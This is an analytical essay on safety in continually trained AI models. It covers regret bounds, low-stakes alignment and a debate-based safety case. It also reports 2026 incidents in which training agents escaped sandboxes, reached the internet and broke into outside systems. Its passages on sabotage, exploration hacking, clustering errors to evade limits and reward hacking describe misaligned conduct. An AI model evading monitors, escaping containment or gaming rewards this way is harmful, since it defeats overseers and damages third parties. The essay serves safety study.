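Suppose a model loses an average of 0.001 units of reward per answer, or 1,000 units over a million answers. Its regret would be the same whether it lost 0.001 units on every answer or gave 999,999 perfect answers and one that lost 1,000 units.

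The theory rules out that second possibility only by assuming that the reward is capped. If the cap allows differences of up to about 5.1, as the measured κ suggests, advice that kills someone counts as no worse than about five answers that are each one unit below the best. A higher cap would help little, because comparisons are a poor way to measure very large differences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that is 5 units worse wins about one comparison in 150, and one that is 10 units worse wins about one in 22,000. In 50 comparisons, the first has a 71% chance of losing every time, and the second almost certainly will.

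A small average loss does limit how often large losses occur. If the average loss is 0.001, at most one answer in 5,000 can lose 5 units or more, which still allows 200 in a million. To lower the limit on the expected number to 0.01 in a million, the developer would need an average loss 20,000 times smaller. The bounds shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so this would take 400 million times as much data.

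Even the greatest-width rule, whose guarantee covers every single prompt, relies on the same cap.

Under the KL penalty, the trained policy can still give every answer the reference policy could, including dangerous ones. With rewards between 0 and 1 and η = 1, a dangerous answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times will still appear at least about 370 times in a billion after training, even if the reward model scores it correctly. A weaker penalty lowers this minimum a great deal, but never to zero.

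### When no single decision matters much

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described low-stakes alignment, a setting in which good average behaviour is enough. It depends on ρ, the most any one decision can change total utility, and on the latency k, the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can account for a mistake. The aim is to keep total utility over T decisions within order ρk√T of what an aligned system would achieve.

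Dividing the total shortfall by T gives an average shortfall of ρk/√T. Ignoring constants, with ρ = 1 and k = 10, the average falls to 0.01 after a million decisions. With k = 1,000, reaching 0.01 takes 10 billion decisions.

Christiano defines the value of a decision as the expected utility if the system makes it and then behaves as an aligned system would. The total shortfall is then the sum of the value lost at each step, which has the same form as regret. If the training objective measures these values correctly, continued training keeps the sum small. When people start asking for something new, the model may do badly until retraining corrects it, but low stakes limit the harm. The √T rate is proved only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano thought a similar result was plausible if the comparison is with the best model that training could find.

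His definition counts all the later consequences of a decision, while the reward in a dueling bandit covers a single answer. Deleting the only backup of a database might barely affect a user's rating that day, but it makes ρ large. Whether a setting is low-stakes therefore depends on what the system can do, including whether it could quickly interfere with its own training.

A system can also cause harm when the stakes of each decision are low. Christiano pointed out that things could deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that nobody understands. His argument for continued training also holds only if the objective is correct. Continued training on a flawed objective, such as the user ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, reinforces the flaw.

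### Online training in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case that relies on learning during deployment. Its example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

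People may be unable to judge such work directly, so in the sketch, developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a simulated human judge decides who won, which determines the reward. In deployment, the agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns output such as a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Throughout deployment, they use debate to evaluate every action and retrain the agent every k steps on the same reward as in training. They use the output only if it also survives several rounds of debate by a separately trained checker.

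The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Online training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Buhl and colleagues suggest a regret bound of order ρk√T + ρε′T, where T is the number of decisions. The second term comes from mistakes that the reward doesn't catch, so further training can't remove them. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 1,000 after a million decisions. The two are equal after 100 million decisions, and beyond that the second is larger.

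The first claim requires what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the agent isn't missing high rewards by leaving some strategies untried. In bandit theory, the algorithm decides which answers to test, so one can prove that it tests every plausible one. A language model generates its own answers and might systematically avoid some of them, which alignment researchers call exploration hacking. If a debater never uses a strong counterargument, training can't reinforce it. The results on greedy sampling don't rule this out, because they assume that the policy produces each answer with exactly the probability the formula prescribes.

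Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain such a guarantee. One of their ideas is to draw many answers from a trusted model and take the best, which sets a minimum for what the agent should have found. Another is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably not performing below its ability. They strongly expect to need new methods for examining a model's internals as well.

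The fourth claim depends on how errors cluster. Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, 30 or more will occur in about one run in four million. But an agent that wanted to do harm could concentrate its errors in one run. Over 1,000 runs, an average of 0.1% allows 10,000 errors, enough to fill an entire run. The limit therefore has to hold within each run, and retraining has to happen quickly enough to enforce it. If the model updates only every 100 actions, the agent could take all 30 bad actions before the first correction.

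Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Besides exploration, it requires that human judgements have no large systematic errors and that the debate format prevent debaters from winning with a false argument merely because its flaw is too hard to find.

### Actions that retraining can't undo

Retraining can't undo an action the agent has already taken. If a single action can cause a catastrophe, the fourth claim fails by definition. Buhl and colleagues accept that the third fails too, because an agent could behave well under training until it had an opportunity to do serious harm. Conservative exploration has a similar weakness, since it limits only the running total of losses. If a learner is allowed to lose 0.05 units per round and uses none of that allowance for a million rounds, it could then lose 50,000 units on one answer.

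One reply is to make the deployment low-stakes by restricting what the agent can do, as the offline datacentre does. Buhl and colleagues think early, very capable systems might do valuable alignment research under such conditions. Much of the case for safety then depends on the model's containment rather than its behaviour. The restrictions also rule out many uses people want agents for, such as managing a live service.

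Another option is to have the agent propose several actions and use debate to evaluate them before any takes effect. If 0.1% of proposals are harmful and the check misses 1% of those, about ten harmful actions per million proposals get through. That is a hundred times fewer than without the check, but still too many if even one is unacceptable. The miss rate could also be far higher than 1% if the proposing and checking models fail to recognize the same harms. Buhl and colleagues hope that this approach could repair the third claim, and expect it to repair the fourth only partly.

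Checking individual actions also works poorly against harm that builds up slowly, such as a series of true but subtly misleading statements. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for an agent to coordinate such a series across runs, but researchers still remember any misleading papers they have read.

### When exploration in training reached the outside world

The case for separating training from deployment assumes that exploration before release harms nobody. This is a fair assumption for text, because a terrible answer may be unpleasant for the annotator who reads it but normally has no other effect. An agent with tools acts while it explores, so its mistakes are harmless only if its environment keeps them from affecting anything outside.

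In September 2026 this failed during a training run at OpenAI. An agent got past internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff would pause a run if they couldn't dismiss an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes (Fortune, 2026). Under that rule, the run should have stopped after about 45 minutes. In Christiano's terms, the delay increased the latency, since the agent could keep acting before anyone corrected it.

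OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October with internet access barred. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said agents testing its defences had found ways to escape and reach the live internet, and it had since made repairs. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

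Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training over the summer. In July, during an evaluation, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes. OpenAI said many other workloads would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements.

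Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by then, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or an updated monitor. In November, Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had caused this delay.

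Exploration can also do harm later, through what the model learns from it. A bandit learner that tries a bad action gets a low reward and switches to other actions, but if the reward is faulty, training makes the bad action more common. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found cases where training had rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environments.

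Anthropic tested this effect by training a model on 80 of its own environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models. Another language model simulated all the tools, and the training mix was deliberately bad, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. The result still makes the effect a practical concern, especially since Anthropic had flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix during a review in the spring, for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks.

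### What a release test covers once the model changes

If a model gives no dangerous answers to 10,000 test prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate of dangerous answers on similar prompts is below about 3 in 10,000. That bound applies only to the version tested, so it does not cover the model after an update.

| Way of updating | What the developer can verify | What remains unverified |
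|---|---|---|
| Frozen release | The exact model that users get | Behaviour in situations the test left out |
| Gated batches | Each version, within the time allowed for testing | Faults that only longer tests would find |
| Continuous updates | The update procedure and samples of past versions | The version now answering users |

Tests of a frozen model can still miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access. Anthropic likewise acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as that seen in its summer incidents.

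OpenAI recommends that evaluations match the kinds and lengths of tasks that a model performs in real use. This is hard to do when the model is updated frequently. If a service like Cursor's Composer updates every five hours, a test of a two-day task can't finish before the next version arrives.

A gate also works only if the developer is willing to hold a version back. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

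The best update schedule depends partly on how much harm a faulty model could do. Suppose one update in 1,000 has a serious fault that testing misses, and the next update removes it. A service that updates every two hours will have about four faulty versions a year, each in use for two hours. One that updates every three months will have a faulty version about once in 250 years, but for three months. Either way, users spend an average of about nine hours a year with a faulty model. The schedules are about equally good if mistakes are minor and reversible, but the frequent one is about a thousand times riskier if two hours are enough for a disaster. Small updates may well cause fewer faults than large ones, which would narrow the difference.

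A developer can apply a test result to later versions by limiting what updates can change. If updates change only the rule for choosing among the language model's 64 candidate answers, the chance of showing a particular kind of dangerous answer can't exceed 64 times the rate at which the model generates them, however the rule changes. To keep that chance below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 1.9 million test answers from the model without a dangerous one. If updates change the whole model but none can raise any answer's probability by more than 1%, the tested rate can grow at most 2.7-fold over 100 updates. Over 1,000 updates it could grow 21,000-fold, so the developer has to test again well before then. A KL penalty doesn't provide such a limit, because it restricts the average change and can allow a large change for a rare answer.

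METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies already call for evaluations, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models at its highest risk level, "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Amodei has proposed a law requiring a risk assessment before each new training run and before internal use, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

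OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses models covered by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act. The California law requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. This requirement is hard to apply to a long series of small updates, which together may change the model a great deal even if no single update is substantial.

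The EU's AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn, although they do not apply yet. If the provider specified a change in advance and included it in the original assessment, the change does not count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. To use this rule for a chatbot that learns from its users, a provider would have to state beforehand how much the model's behaviour could change.
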